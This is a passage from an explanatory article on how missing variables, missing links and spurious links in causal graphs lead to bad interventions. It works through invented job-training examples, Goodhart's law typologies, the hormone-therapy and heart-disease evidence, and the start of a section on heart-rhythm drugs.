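# Structural errors in causal models used to choose interventions: missing variables, missing links and spurious links

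## What a causal graph says about acting, and how it can be wrong

A causal graph is a diagram of cause and effect. Its nodes are variables, such as a patient's blood pressure or a country's inflation rate, and an arrow (or link) from A to B means that A directly affects B. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The approach grew out of work by the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its modern form in the 1980s, and it has since spread through epidemiology, economics, psychology and machine learning.

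People mostly want causal graphs in order to act. An agent (a person, institution or program) wants to change one variable, the target, and can set another, the intervention variable. It has records of how the two have behaved in the past, and it uses the graph to predict from these records what would happen if it intervened. If the graph has the wrong variables or links, it contains a structural error, and the prediction can fail however good the records are. The agent may then set the right variable to the wrong value, or spend effort on a variable that doesn't affect the target, even though its data seem to support the choice.

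Causal graphs can represent feedback despite the ban on loops. Feedback is common in real systems; for example, income raises spending, which raises income. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the standard solution, which is to date the variables. Income in one period then affects spending in the next, and no arrow runs back in time.

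### Seeing and setting

A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but not if someone pushed the needle down by hand. An observed value carries information about its causes, and so about their other effects, but a value that the agent imposes does not. Pearl writes do(X = x) to mean that the agent sets X to x from outside. P(Y | X = x) is the chance of Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the chance of Y if the agent makes X equal x.

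To represent setting X to x on a causal graph, the agent erases every arrow that points into X, fixes X at x, and leaves all the other arrows and mechanisms unchanged. A randomised trial removes the usual influences on X in the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, but in a trial a coin flip decides.

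Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are likelier to enrol, and likelier to find work whether they enrol or not. Some made-up numbers show how bad this can get. Let U be motivation, and let a fair coin decide it: half of all people have U = 1 and half have U = 0. Let X = 1 mean that a person takes the training, which happens with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0. Let Y = 1 mean that the person finds work, with

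P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.6U − 0.1X.

So the training does harm. Whatever a person's motivation, it cuts the chance of a job by ten points, perhaps by using up time that would have gone on looking for one. Among 1,000 people the records come out like this:

| | Trained (X = 1) | Untrained (X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated (U = 1) | 280 of 400 find work (0.70) | 80 of 100 find work (0.80) |
| Unmotivated (U = 0) | 10 of 100 find work (0.10) | 80 of 400 find work (0.20) |
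| Everyone | 290 of 500 find work (0.58) | 160 of 500 find work (0.32) |

The trained do far better overall, 0.58 against 0.32, and worse in each row. The reason is that four in five of the trained have high motivation, against one in five of the untrained. To learn what the training itself does, the agent has to compare like with like within each level of U and then average over the levels as they occur in the whole population. This is adjustment:

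P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | X = x, U = u) × P(U = u)

For X = 1 that gives 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.40, and for X = 0 it gives 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50. Here, observing X = 1 instead of setting it changes only the weights on the two job rates, which gives the raw figure of 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.58.

A ministry whose graph is just X → Y has nothing to adjust for, because nothing in that graph affects X. It therefore treats the raw figures as forecasts and expects 58 percent to be in work if everyone trains and 32 percent if nobody does. It trains everyone, and 40 percent find work. Before the reform the figure was 45 percent, and closing the programme would have raised it to 50. The ministry's regret, which is how much worse the target turns out than under the best available intervention, is 0.10. Its disappointment is larger, 0.18, because it had expected 0.58. Even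 ten million records would only have made its estimate of 0.58 more precise.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, use a simple rule in which the agent adjusts for the direct causes of X. If the target is one of those causes, no adjustment is needed, because setting X does not change the target. Other sets of variables also work if they block every misleading connection between X and the target and include no variable that lies on a causal path between the two. The rule assumes that the graph includes all the common causes, which Wang and colleagues call causal sufficiency. The ministry's graph does not meet this condition.

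### Graphs that fit the same data

Data only partly determine the right causal graph. If two variables X and Y correlate and nobody has measured anything else, the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit equally well, but setting X changes Y only in the first.

With three variables there is more to go on. Suppose that X and Z correlate, but that the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the three graphs that produce this pattern, if no hidden common causes are at work. They disagree about what an agent could achieve:

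| Graph | Does setting X change Z? | Does setting Y change Z? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | yes | yes |
| X ← Y → Z | no | yes |
| X ← Y ← Z | no | no |

Graphs that imply the same independences in observed data are Markov equivalent. Ambuehl and colleagues explain a quick test for this, due to Verma and Pearl: two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-colliders. A v-collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that have no link between them, like Y in X → Y ← Z. It produces a distinctive pattern in the data, in which X and Z are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same Y. If a university admits people either for their ability or for their parents' donations, then wealth is a sign of lower ability among its students, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

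In the training example, reversing one arrow changes the predicted effect of the intervention. Suppose the ministry starts to record motivation, and a critic objects that the survey went out after enrolment and that the training is what makes people motivated. The critic's graph has X → U where the earlier account had U → X. Both graphs link every pair of variables, so neither has a v-collider, and they are Markov equivalent, which means the table of 1,000 people fits both exactly. But in the critic's graph nothing affects X, and motivation is a mediator, a variable through which the intervention affects the target. If that graph is correct, training everyone would put 58 percent in work, and the adjusted figure of 0.40 would be wrong. Adjusting for every variable that can be measured is therefore a bad rule, because an agent needs the graph to know which ones to adjust for.

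Outside information can distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well. Here the date of the survey would be enough, since effects do not precede their causes. Experiments can also help, though an experimenter who can set only one variable at a time may have to experiment on all but one of the variables before a single graph remains. Some assumptions about the mathematical form of the effects help too, such as linear effects with random terms that are not normally distributed. Without any of these, good fit is weak evidence for a graph. Pearl (2011) illustrates this in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* with a joke model in which barometer readings cause rain and the average age in Los Angeles is above three. The model is testable and passes, but only because of the claim about age. Pearl concludes that data can test only a tiny portion of the assumptions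 behind such a study, and that the rest depends on scientific judgement.

### Missing variables, missing links, spurious links

A missing variable is one that matters to the effect of the intervention but is absent from the agent's graph. Motivation is missing from the ministry's graph. It is a common cause (or confounder), which means that it affects both the intervention variable and the target and so makes them correlate. A graph can leave out some variables without their counting as missing. If training leads to work by way of job interviews, an arrow straight from training to work is still correct without them, because "direct" means direct relative to the variables in the graph. The convention is stricter for common causes. If a DAG shows no common cause of two variables, it implies that none exists.

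A missing link is a real direct effect that the graph leaves out. If the ministry's analysts include motivation but draw no arrow from training to work, they attribute the whole difference between the trained and the untrained to motivation. They conclude that the programme neither helps nor harms people's chances of work, and forecast 45 percent in work whether they expand it or close it. If the minister likes opening training centres, the analysts have no reason to object, and the regret is again 0.10.

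A spurious link is a direct effect that the graph includes but that does not exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. It makes her eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it gives her migraines. She has a migraine on about 65 percent of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12 percent of the others. If she concludes that bananas cause migraines, she gives them up. But her risk of a migraine is 26 percent whether she makes herself eat a banana or not, so she loses the pleasure without lowering her risk. If a banana is worth 1 unit and a migraine −20, the expected value is −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so abstaining has a regret of one unit.

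A reversed link points in the wrong direction, so it is both a spurious link and a missing link. For example, someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow has reversed the link from height to playing basketball.

The would-be giant in that last case chose the wrong variable to act on, so no amount of practice would help, whereas the ministry chose a variable that matters but gave it the wrong value. A missing variable can also lead an agent to act on the wrong variable. Suppose the ministry could raise motivation directly, say by mentoring, at the same cost as training. Setting U = 1 for everyone and letting people enrol as they please would put 72 percent in work (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80). An agent without U in its graph cannot consider this option. If mentoring is available, the regret from training everyone rises from 0.10 to 0.32.

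### Why leaving a link out is the stronger claim

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than putting one in, though people who draw these graphs tend to worry about the arrows they include. An arrow from A to B stands for a possible effect; its strength is estimated from the data and may be zero. Omitting the arrow fixes the strength at zero, whatever the data show. In Pearl's account, the absence of an arrow is what makes the empirical claim. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to the pitfalls of drawing such graphs, calls for an arrow if one suspects that changing A would change B for at least one individual, or is merely unwilling to rule that out. Leaving out every directed path from A to B therefore assumes that changing A would change B for nobody. A lack of correlation doesn't justify this assumption, since an effect that helps some people and hurts as many others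 can cancel out in the totals.

Peters and Bühlmann proved the asymmetry. A graph correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, whatever the strengths of the true links, exactly when it contains every true link, however many spurious links it also contains. To compare a mistaken graph with the true one, they count the ordered pairs of variables for which the mistaken graph can give a wrong forecast of what setting one does to the other. In their example, one variable affects a second, and both affect three others, which gives twenty pairs. Adding a spurious link between two of the three effects leaves all twenty forecasts correct. Reversing the link between the two causes can make eight wrong, the most that a single wrong link can cause among five variables. The usual measure counts wrong links, so it scores each of these mistakes as one.

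This qualifies a statement by Ambuehl and colleagues, who write that an agent interested in interventions needs a graph identical to the true one, or it will mispredict some of them. Identity is what it takes to choose among Markov-equivalent graphs. A graph with surplus links passes too, if the agent has data enough to estimate their strengths. (A wrong graph can also be harmless to a particular agent because its mistakes do not touch the action and outcomes that the agent cares about.)

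Spurious links do harm when they are combined with other problems, such as a missing variable. Suppose Cheryl's graph includes the potassium deficiency but keeps the spurious arrow from bananas to migraines, and a blood test shows her which days she is deficient. She would find migraines on 90 percent of deficient days and 10 percent of other days, whether or not she ate a banana, so she would set the arrow's strength to zero. If the graph left out the deficiency, she would attribute the correlation it produced to the arrow. Spurious links can also hurt an agent that assumes a link's strength instead of measuring it, or one that has little data. Each extra yes-or-no variable to adjust for doubles the number of groups to compare, and small groups give erratic averages. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) criticizes both ways of scoring graphs on practical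 grounds: counting wrong links often overstates the harm of spurious ones, while Peters and Bühlmann's measure doesn't penalize them at all. It proposes comparing the forecast distributions themselves, after estimating the links' strengths from data.

A result by Eliaz and co-authors, reported by Ambuehl and colleagues, shows how large a false correlation a missing link can produce. Medical researchers who want to know whether salt shortens life seldom have time to wait, so they look at blood pressure, which correlates with both salt and longevity. Their graph is a chain, salt → blood pressure → longevity, with no other connection between salt and longevity. If the variables are normally distributed, the graph implies that the correlation between salt and longevity is the product of the other two. Both of those can be about 0.7 even when salt and longevity are uncorrelated, and the researchers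 would then infer a correlation of about 0.5. That is the largest false correlation possible with one intermediate variable, but with enough well-chosen ones it can come arbitrarily close to 1.

### Structure, function and randomness

Structural errors are one of several kinds of mistake that can spoil an intervention. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Shovelain, 2025) classifies these mistakes by what an agent has to know. In a full causal model, each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and its own random term. The agent can therefore be wrong about the structure (which variables and arrows there are), the functions (how the causes combine), or the randomness (how the random terms are distributed). Structure comes first because a function with the wrong variables as inputs is unlikely to be right.

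In the ministry example, leaving out motivation was a structural error. If the ministry had every arrow right but believed that training adds ten points to a person's chances when it takes ten away, it would have made a functional error, with the same regret of 0.10. If it had the arrows and functions right but believed that nine people in ten are motivated, it would have made an error about randomness. It would forecast 74 percent in work without training and get 50. The disappointment would be large, but there would be no regret, because no training was still the better choice. Bagiński and Shovelain note that errors about randomness are mild in this way when the random part merely adds to the target, and serious when the best action depends on it. They call a case a Goodhart failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the agent can see, in hindsight, that it should have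 chosen a different intervention.

The types of error are harder to separate in practice than on paper. The old belief that a little alcohol is healthier than none has been classified as a functional error. It weakened once researchers took into account that many teetotallers used to drink heavily. By the definitions used in that classification, the error looks structural, because the graph left out past drinking, a common cause of present abstinence and present ill health.

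The second dimension of their typology is the reason for the mistake. In a learning failure, the graph was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right where or when the agent learned it but is wrong where or when the agent uses it. In a non-interference failure, it would have stayed right if the agent had not acted, but the action had effects through channels the graph did not include. (Strictly speaking, they add, setting a variable cannot change a causal graph, so apparent breakage is a sign that something was missing.) Bagiński and Shovelain consider the distinction between learning and transfer failures unimportant for their purposes, since they care whether the graph is fit for future use. The distinction does matter for an agent that hopes to catch its mistake in time, because more study of the original population can expose a learning failure, while detecting a transfer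 failure requires data from the new population.

### Causal Goodhart, drawn three ways

"Goodhart" in that title refers to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* splits the law into four mechanisms by which a proxy, a measure that correlates with the goal, stops working when an agent optimises it. In the regressional form, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal form, the old relation does not hold at extreme values, and in the adversarial form, other people game the proxy. The causal form is the one that concerns graphs. The proxy and the goal correlate, but not because the proxy affects the goal, so raising the proxy does not advance the goal, as in Garrabrant's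 example of the aspiring basketball player.

Garrabrant also offers a test for telling the causal form from the other three. The problem disappears in the causal form, but not in the others, if the agent selects cases with a high proxy instead of making the proxy high. An employer looking for recruits likely to do well gets the full 0.58 by picking people who chose to train, while the ministry gets 0.40 by making people train. Garrabrant thought such errors were easy to avoid and could not think of a good example from AI. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, have since found that learning on a causal structure without accounting for it makes a proxy diverge from the true goal.

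In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) kept the name "causal Goodhart" but changed which cases it covers. They use it for cases where a regulator's own action destroys the relation between metric and goal, which can happen even if the regulator has no false beliefs. For example, someone who uses a good model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds a great many in one area, slows the wind there and invalidates the model. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three sub-types by where the regulator intervenes. The regulator can act on a shared cause of metric and goal, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and the scores on two tests no longer track each other as closely. It can act on an intermediary between the goal and the metric, so that the metric no longer tracks the goal. Or it can manipulate the metric directly, as when a teacher alters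 the grades.

Their scheme classifies simple ignorance of the graph separately. A regulator that overlooks a shared cause, an intermediary or an additional cause, and then selects using its mistaken model, falls under regressional or extremal Goodhart. The ministry's error, which is causal Goodhart in Garrabrant's original sense, therefore fits in two places. It is an ignored shared cause as long as the ministry only selects people, and something close to metric manipulation once the ministry enrols them itself. Bagiński and Shovelain are closer to Garrabrant's original sense. They treat causal Goodhart as a failure to understand the structure, extremal Goodhart as a functional error, and adversarial Goodhart as a change in the environment between learning and acting. They also trace regressional Goodhart to structure, specifically to an arrow from the intervention to the measure that bypasses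 the target.

Manheim and Garrabrant are somewhat inconsistent about whether causal Goodhart requires a false belief. They say it doesn't, but then attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a simple lack of foresight. In Manheim's later essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, it is always a mistake of understanding. His example is a planner who kills birds because they eat the crops, forgetting that the birds also eat other pests. Manheim describes this as an action that changes the causal structure. In Bagiński and Shovelain's terms, the structure never changed, and the planner's graph lacked the links from birds to pests and from pests to crops. Manheim warns that an agent that tries to limit its side effects will estimate them with the same faulty graph, and this warning holds under either description.

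## Hormone therapy and heart disease: which variable was missing?

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that a woman's ovaries stop making at menopause. It relieves hot flushes and protects bones, and in the 1980s and 1990s many doctors thought it also prevented heart disease. That belief rested largely on observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to do and what happens to them afterwards. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. In the 1990s more than one American woman in four took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Then a large randomised trial found more heart disease among the women on hormones. Confounding, in which the causal model is missing a common cause,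 may have been the smaller part of the error, although people often retell the case as a warning about it.

### What the nurses' records showed

The best-known evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled 121,700 American nurses in 1976 and has sent them a questionnaire every two years since. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 of these women after menopause for up to 20 years, and 1,258 of them had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjusting for age, women currently on hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken them. Adjusting for weight, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol and family history raised the figure to 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.52 to 0.71. Also adjusting for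 diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64.

The graph behind this analysis has an arrow from hormones to heart disease, and arrows from smoking, weight and the other measured risk factors into both. Grodstein and colleagues addressed the objection that the nurses had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones. They argued that the nurses had similar medical knowledge and access to care, and that the result hardly changed among those who saw a doctor regularly or who had no known risk factors. They concluded that lifestyle probably didn't explain the result. Other studies found similar results. A 1998 meta-analysis put the relative risk at 0.70 for oestrogen alone and 0.66 for oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin.

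### The trial

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested the belief on mostly healthy women. Its investigators enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus, and randomly assigned them to a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo, so income and habits could differ between the groups only by chance. They planned to follow the women for 8.5 years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial because the increase in breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms outweighed the benefits.

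*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* reported the results that July. Coronary heart disease occurred in 164 of the 8,506 women on hormones and 122 of the 8,102 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in two groups, was 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. Adjusting for the investigators' repeated looks at the data widened the interval to 0.85 to 1.97, so the trial was only modest evidence that the pills harm the heart. It was much stronger evidence against the old belief that they protect it, since even 0.85 means a 15 percent reduction, well short of the 40 to 50 percent that observational studies had suggested.

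For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the hormones caused 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Grodstein and colleagues had calculated that the combined pills would prevent about two cases of heart disease and stroke per 10,000 women in their late fifties. A parallel WHI trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that this trial also ended early, because oestrogen caused extra strokes and did not protect the heart.

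So the nurses' graph was wrong, at least for the women in the trial. The popular correction adds a common cause of hormone use and heart health. In this account, women who took hormones were richer and more careful of their health, and those advantages protected their hearts whether or not the pills did anything.

The rival corrections add variables for time since menopause and time since starting hormones. Hormones may affect arteries differently soon after menopause than fifteen years later, and they may be most dangerous in the first year or two of use. Omitting either variable can mislead an agent even if it is not a common cause of hormone use and heart disease. Time since menopause, for example, needs only an arrow into heart disease, provided that the hormones' effect depends on it.

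### How strong would a common cause have to be?

A short derivation shows how much damage a missing common cause can do. Suppose that the target Y depends on the treatment X and on an unrecorded variable U in a straight-line way:

Y = a + bX + cU + e

Here b is the true effect of X, c is the effect of U, and e is chance, unrelated to X or U. An analyst who lacks U fits a line to Y and X alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, and substituting the equation for Y gives

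Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = b + c × Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

The last fraction is the slope of U on X. If X is a yes-or-no treatment, it's simply the difference in average U between treated and untreated people. In words:

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of U on Y) × (slope of U on X)

The job-training figures fit this exactly, since −0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.26, which is the difference between 0.58 and 0.32. The bias is a product, so it is zero if U has no effect on the target or is equally common in both groups.

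The same formula can be applied to the nurses' data. Those who had never taken hormones had about 18.5 coronary events per 10,000 woman-years, so a relative risk of 0.61 amounts to about 7.2 fewer. If the pills do nothing, and some healthy trait that the questionnaires missed is present in 80 percent of users and 40 percent of never-users, then the slope of U on X is 0.4 and the trait has to prevent 7.2 / 0.4 = 18 events per 10,000 woman-years. It would have to cut a woman's rate from about 26 to about 8, beyond any effect of smoking, weight, blood pressure and the other factors already accounted for. That would be a very large effect for one trait, though perhaps not for income, education and temperament together.

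VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, offer a way to put the question without guessing how common the trait is. Working with risk ratios, they describe a missing common cause by two numbers. One is the largest factor by which it can multiply the risk of the outcome. The other is the largest factor by which any level of it is commoner in one treatment group than in the other. If these are R and S, such a variable can distort the observed relative risk by at most

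B = R × S / (R + S − 1)

The E-value is the answer when R and S are equal and just large enough to explain the whole result away. Setting both to E and B to the observed relative risk RR gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), a quadratic equation whose relevant solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a protective result, the analyst first inverts the relative risk, so 0.6 becomes 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. Then E = 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) = 1.67 + 1.05, or about 2.7. To make a useless pill seem to cut heart disease by 40 percent, an unmeasured variable would need a risk ratio of about 2.7 with both hormone use and heart disease, after adjustment for the measured variables. VanderWeele and Ding recommend repeating the calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For the nurses, that end is 0.71, which gives an E of about 2.2.

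The E-value is a minimum. A missing variable cannot explain the result if its associations with hormone use and heart disease are both weaker than the E-value, and one that only matches it may also fail to, for instance because it is rare. The healthy trait in the example above had to exceed the E-value on both associations. It cut risk by a factor of 3.3, and women without it were three times as common among never-users as among users (60 percent against 20).

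### What the number leaves out

A doctor can't tell from an E-value of 2.7 whether such a variable exists. The E-value is calculated from the relative risk alone, so two studies with the same relative risk get the same E-value even if one adjusted for a dozen well-measured risk factors and the other for hardly any. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge this and want readers to judge the E-value against the adjustments already made. *Contextualizing E-values for Interpretable Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding Analyses* (2020) adds that comparison to the method, using a study's observed variables as the benchmark. The same comparison can be made roughly for the nurses. Adjusting for all the main coronary risk factors moved the estimate from 0.54 to 0.61, a factor of 1.13, while moving it from 0.61 to 1 takes a factor of 1.64. On a logarithmic scale, the missing variables would have to shift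 the estimate about four times as far as the measured ones did.

Critics worry that researchers treat the E-value as settling whether confounding threatens a result. Kaufman (2020) compares it to the P-value because it reduces a confounder's frequency and its links with the treatment and the outcome to a single number. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed published uses and found that few papers with E-values conclude that confounding threatens their results. The E-values in papers that were confident in their results overlapped in size with those in papers that acknowledged a problem. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* warns that such an easy calculation can become an excuse for not thinking about confounding, and that other biases can still undermine a result.

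The warning about other biases matters most here. If the E-value had existed in 2000, it would have made the nurses' result look fairly robust, and the calculation using the measured risk factors would have made it look even more robust. But both calculations assume that a missing common cause is the only error in the graph.

### Time since starting

"Current use" is an odd intervention variable because a woman of 60 can start hormones, but she can't choose to have taken them safely for the past five years. Many of the current users in the nurses' records had. The analysis also dropped anyone who had already had a heart attack, so the comparison left out the women whom the pills had harmed early on.

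In an invented example of the effect, 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 don't, and 1,000 women in each group have arteries that are already in poor shape. In the first two years, 300 of these vulnerable women have a heart attack on hormones, and 100 have one without them. After that the hormones have no effect, and one in ten of the remaining vulnerable women in each group has an attack. A study that begins in the third year and excludes women with a past attack compares 9,700 users, 700 of them vulnerable, with 9,900 non-users, 900 of them vulnerable. It counts 70 attacks among users and 90 among non-users, a relative risk of 0.79. Over the whole period, the women who started hormones had 370 attacks and those who didn't had 190.

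In the causal graph, an early heart attack is a collider, meaning that hormones and vulnerability both affect it. Vulnerability was equally common in both groups at the start, but it becomes rarer among hormone users than non-users once the study keeps only women without an early attack. This imbalance then distorts the comparison much as a common cause would.

The questionnaires also caused some users to be misclassified, because Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by what she had reported at the start of a two-year period. If a nurse began hormones a month after returning her form and had a heart attack six months later, her heart attack was counted as a non-user's. The study's estimate for women in their first year of recorded use was only 0.40, and Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had little power to judge the first months of treatment. An earlier trial, HERS,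 had given the same pills to 2,763 women who already had heart disease, and found no overall benefit and an apparent rise in risk in the first year.

### The same nurses, analysed as a trial

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyses the Nurses' Health Study, imitating the design of the WHI trial. It treats the records as a sequence of trials. Each trial includes the women who were eligible when it began, and compares later heart disease in those who started oestrogen plus progestin at that point and those who didn't. Women stay in their original group even if they later start or stop the hormones, just as participants in a randomized trial are counted in the group they were first assigned to. A second analysis gives extra weight to women who kept to their first choice, to estimate the effect of the hormones when people actually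 take them.

| Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | Starters against non-starters | Adjusted for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Began within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| Began later | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

The large benefit no longer appears. For the first two years, the result closely matches the trial's, since the WHI's yearly counts for that period (79 events on hormones and 53 on placebo) also give a ratio of 1.42. Over the whole follow-up, the nurses' figure is still lower than the trial's 1.29. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy.

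This does not fit the popular account well. The reanalysis used no new data on the nurses' incomes or habits, so if unmeasured health-consciousness had produced all of the original 0.61, the reanalysis should have found a similar figure. The stroke results don't fit well either. Grodstein and colleagues had found 1.45 times the risk of stroke among women on the combined pills, and the trial found 1.41. If users were so much healthier in general, the observational figure for stroke should also have been too low.

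But the reanalysis doesn't rule out confounding. Its confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the first two years includes 1. Taking a pill for years is also a kind of health habit, so replacing long-term users with starters may remove some confounding as well as survivor bias. Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005) checked this in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, using the WHI's observational study, which ran alongside the trial. After adjustment for age, the observational hazard ratios were 39 to 48 percent lower than those in the trial. To bring the two close together, the researchers had to account for both time since starting therapy and the measured confounders.

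Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, use the episode to teach the danger of including people already on a treatment, which they treat as a separate problem from confounding. The general method, which they call target trial emulation, is to describe the trial that would answer the question and then make the records resemble it as closely as possible, so that eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up all fall at the same moment. They slightly overstate the hormone result when they write that the reanalysis found an increase in risk similar to the trial's, which is true of the first two years but not of the whole period. The method makes the intervention variable something that an agent can set, but it does not correct for a missing common cause.

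### Time since menopause, and the present labels

Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues (2017) report in *Hormone Therapy Use and Risk of Chronic Disease* that nearly 80 percent of the hormone users in the Nurses' Health Study had begun within two years of menopause. The women in the WHI trial were 63 on average, about twelve years past the usual age of menopause. If the effect of hormones depends on the time between menopause and starting therapy, a causal graph without that variable wrongly lets doctors apply either group's results to the other. Before 2002, doctors could apply a result from recently menopausal nurses to women in their sixties. After 2002, prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, including younger women with hot flushes, because of a trial that had enrolled relatively few women like them.

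Researchers still dispute whether the effect depends on when women start therapy. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* argues that trials confirm the observational finding of benefit in women under 60 who start within ten years of menopause. *Hormone therapy risks and benefits*, a commentary on this "timing hypothesis", replies that the worldwide evidence shows no reduction in coronary disease. The original WHI report found no notable difference in the coronary effect by age. The reanalysis by Hernán and colleagues suggested a difference between early and late starters (P = 0.08, or 0.01 after adjusting for adherence), but the estimate for early starters was 0.54 with an interval of 0.19 to 1.51, which is compatible with both strong protection and substantial harm.

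Pooling more studies has not settled which variable was missing. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* combined 26 trials with 47 observational studies and found fewer heart attacks among hormone users only in the observational studies (0.79, interval 0.75 to 0.84). The women in the trials were older and had more existing illness, so the difference could come from confounding, timing or both.

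American regulators have moved towards the timing view. From 2003, labels for oestrogen products began to carry a boxed warning, the most serious kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) asked manufacturers to remove these three risks from the box, arguing that the WHI women were older than those who typically start treatment for hot flushes. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the labels of pills and patches that act on the whole body, and oestrogen-only versions keep a boxed warning about endometrial cancer. The new labels advise considering treatment for moderate to severe hot flushes in women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026 and three more, for oestrogen patches, in October (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises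 Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026).

Officials have not always distinguished between relieving symptoms and preventing heart disease. When the FDA announced the change, its commissioner, Marty Makary, also cited figures suggesting that hormones reduce heart disease. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Removes Black Box Label for Menopause Hormone Replacement Therapy* gives the claimed reduction in cardiovascular disease as 30 to 50 percent, close to what observational studies were reporting before 2002. JoAnn Manson, who worked on both the nurses' paper of 2000 and the reanalysis of 2008, welcomed the new labels but told the Associated Press that the evidence for such broad benefits was less conclusive than Makary had described. The law firm Manatt, in *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, points out that none of the studies cited for the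 change was a large, randomised, placebo-controlled trial. According to MDLinx's *Hormone therapy use for hot flashes and night sweats in menopausal women*, no trial has specifically measured heart attacks and strokes among women who take hormones for hot flushes during the menopausal transition. The newest evidence of a lower risk in that group is also observational.

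## Heart-rhythm drugs: a missing link from treatment to death

Trials that count heart attacks or deaths need many patients and years of follow-up, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate marker or surrogate endpoint, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In the 1980s many doctors treated premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, as a surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack.

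They had some reason to. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an increase in these beats among heart attack survivors went with a fourfold higher death rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively, and US regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders. Doctors widely believed that the drugs must also save lives, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown it. Their causal graph was a chain:

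drug → extra beats → death

Both arrows had evidence behind them. The error was an arrow that the graph lacked, straight from the drug to death.

### The trial

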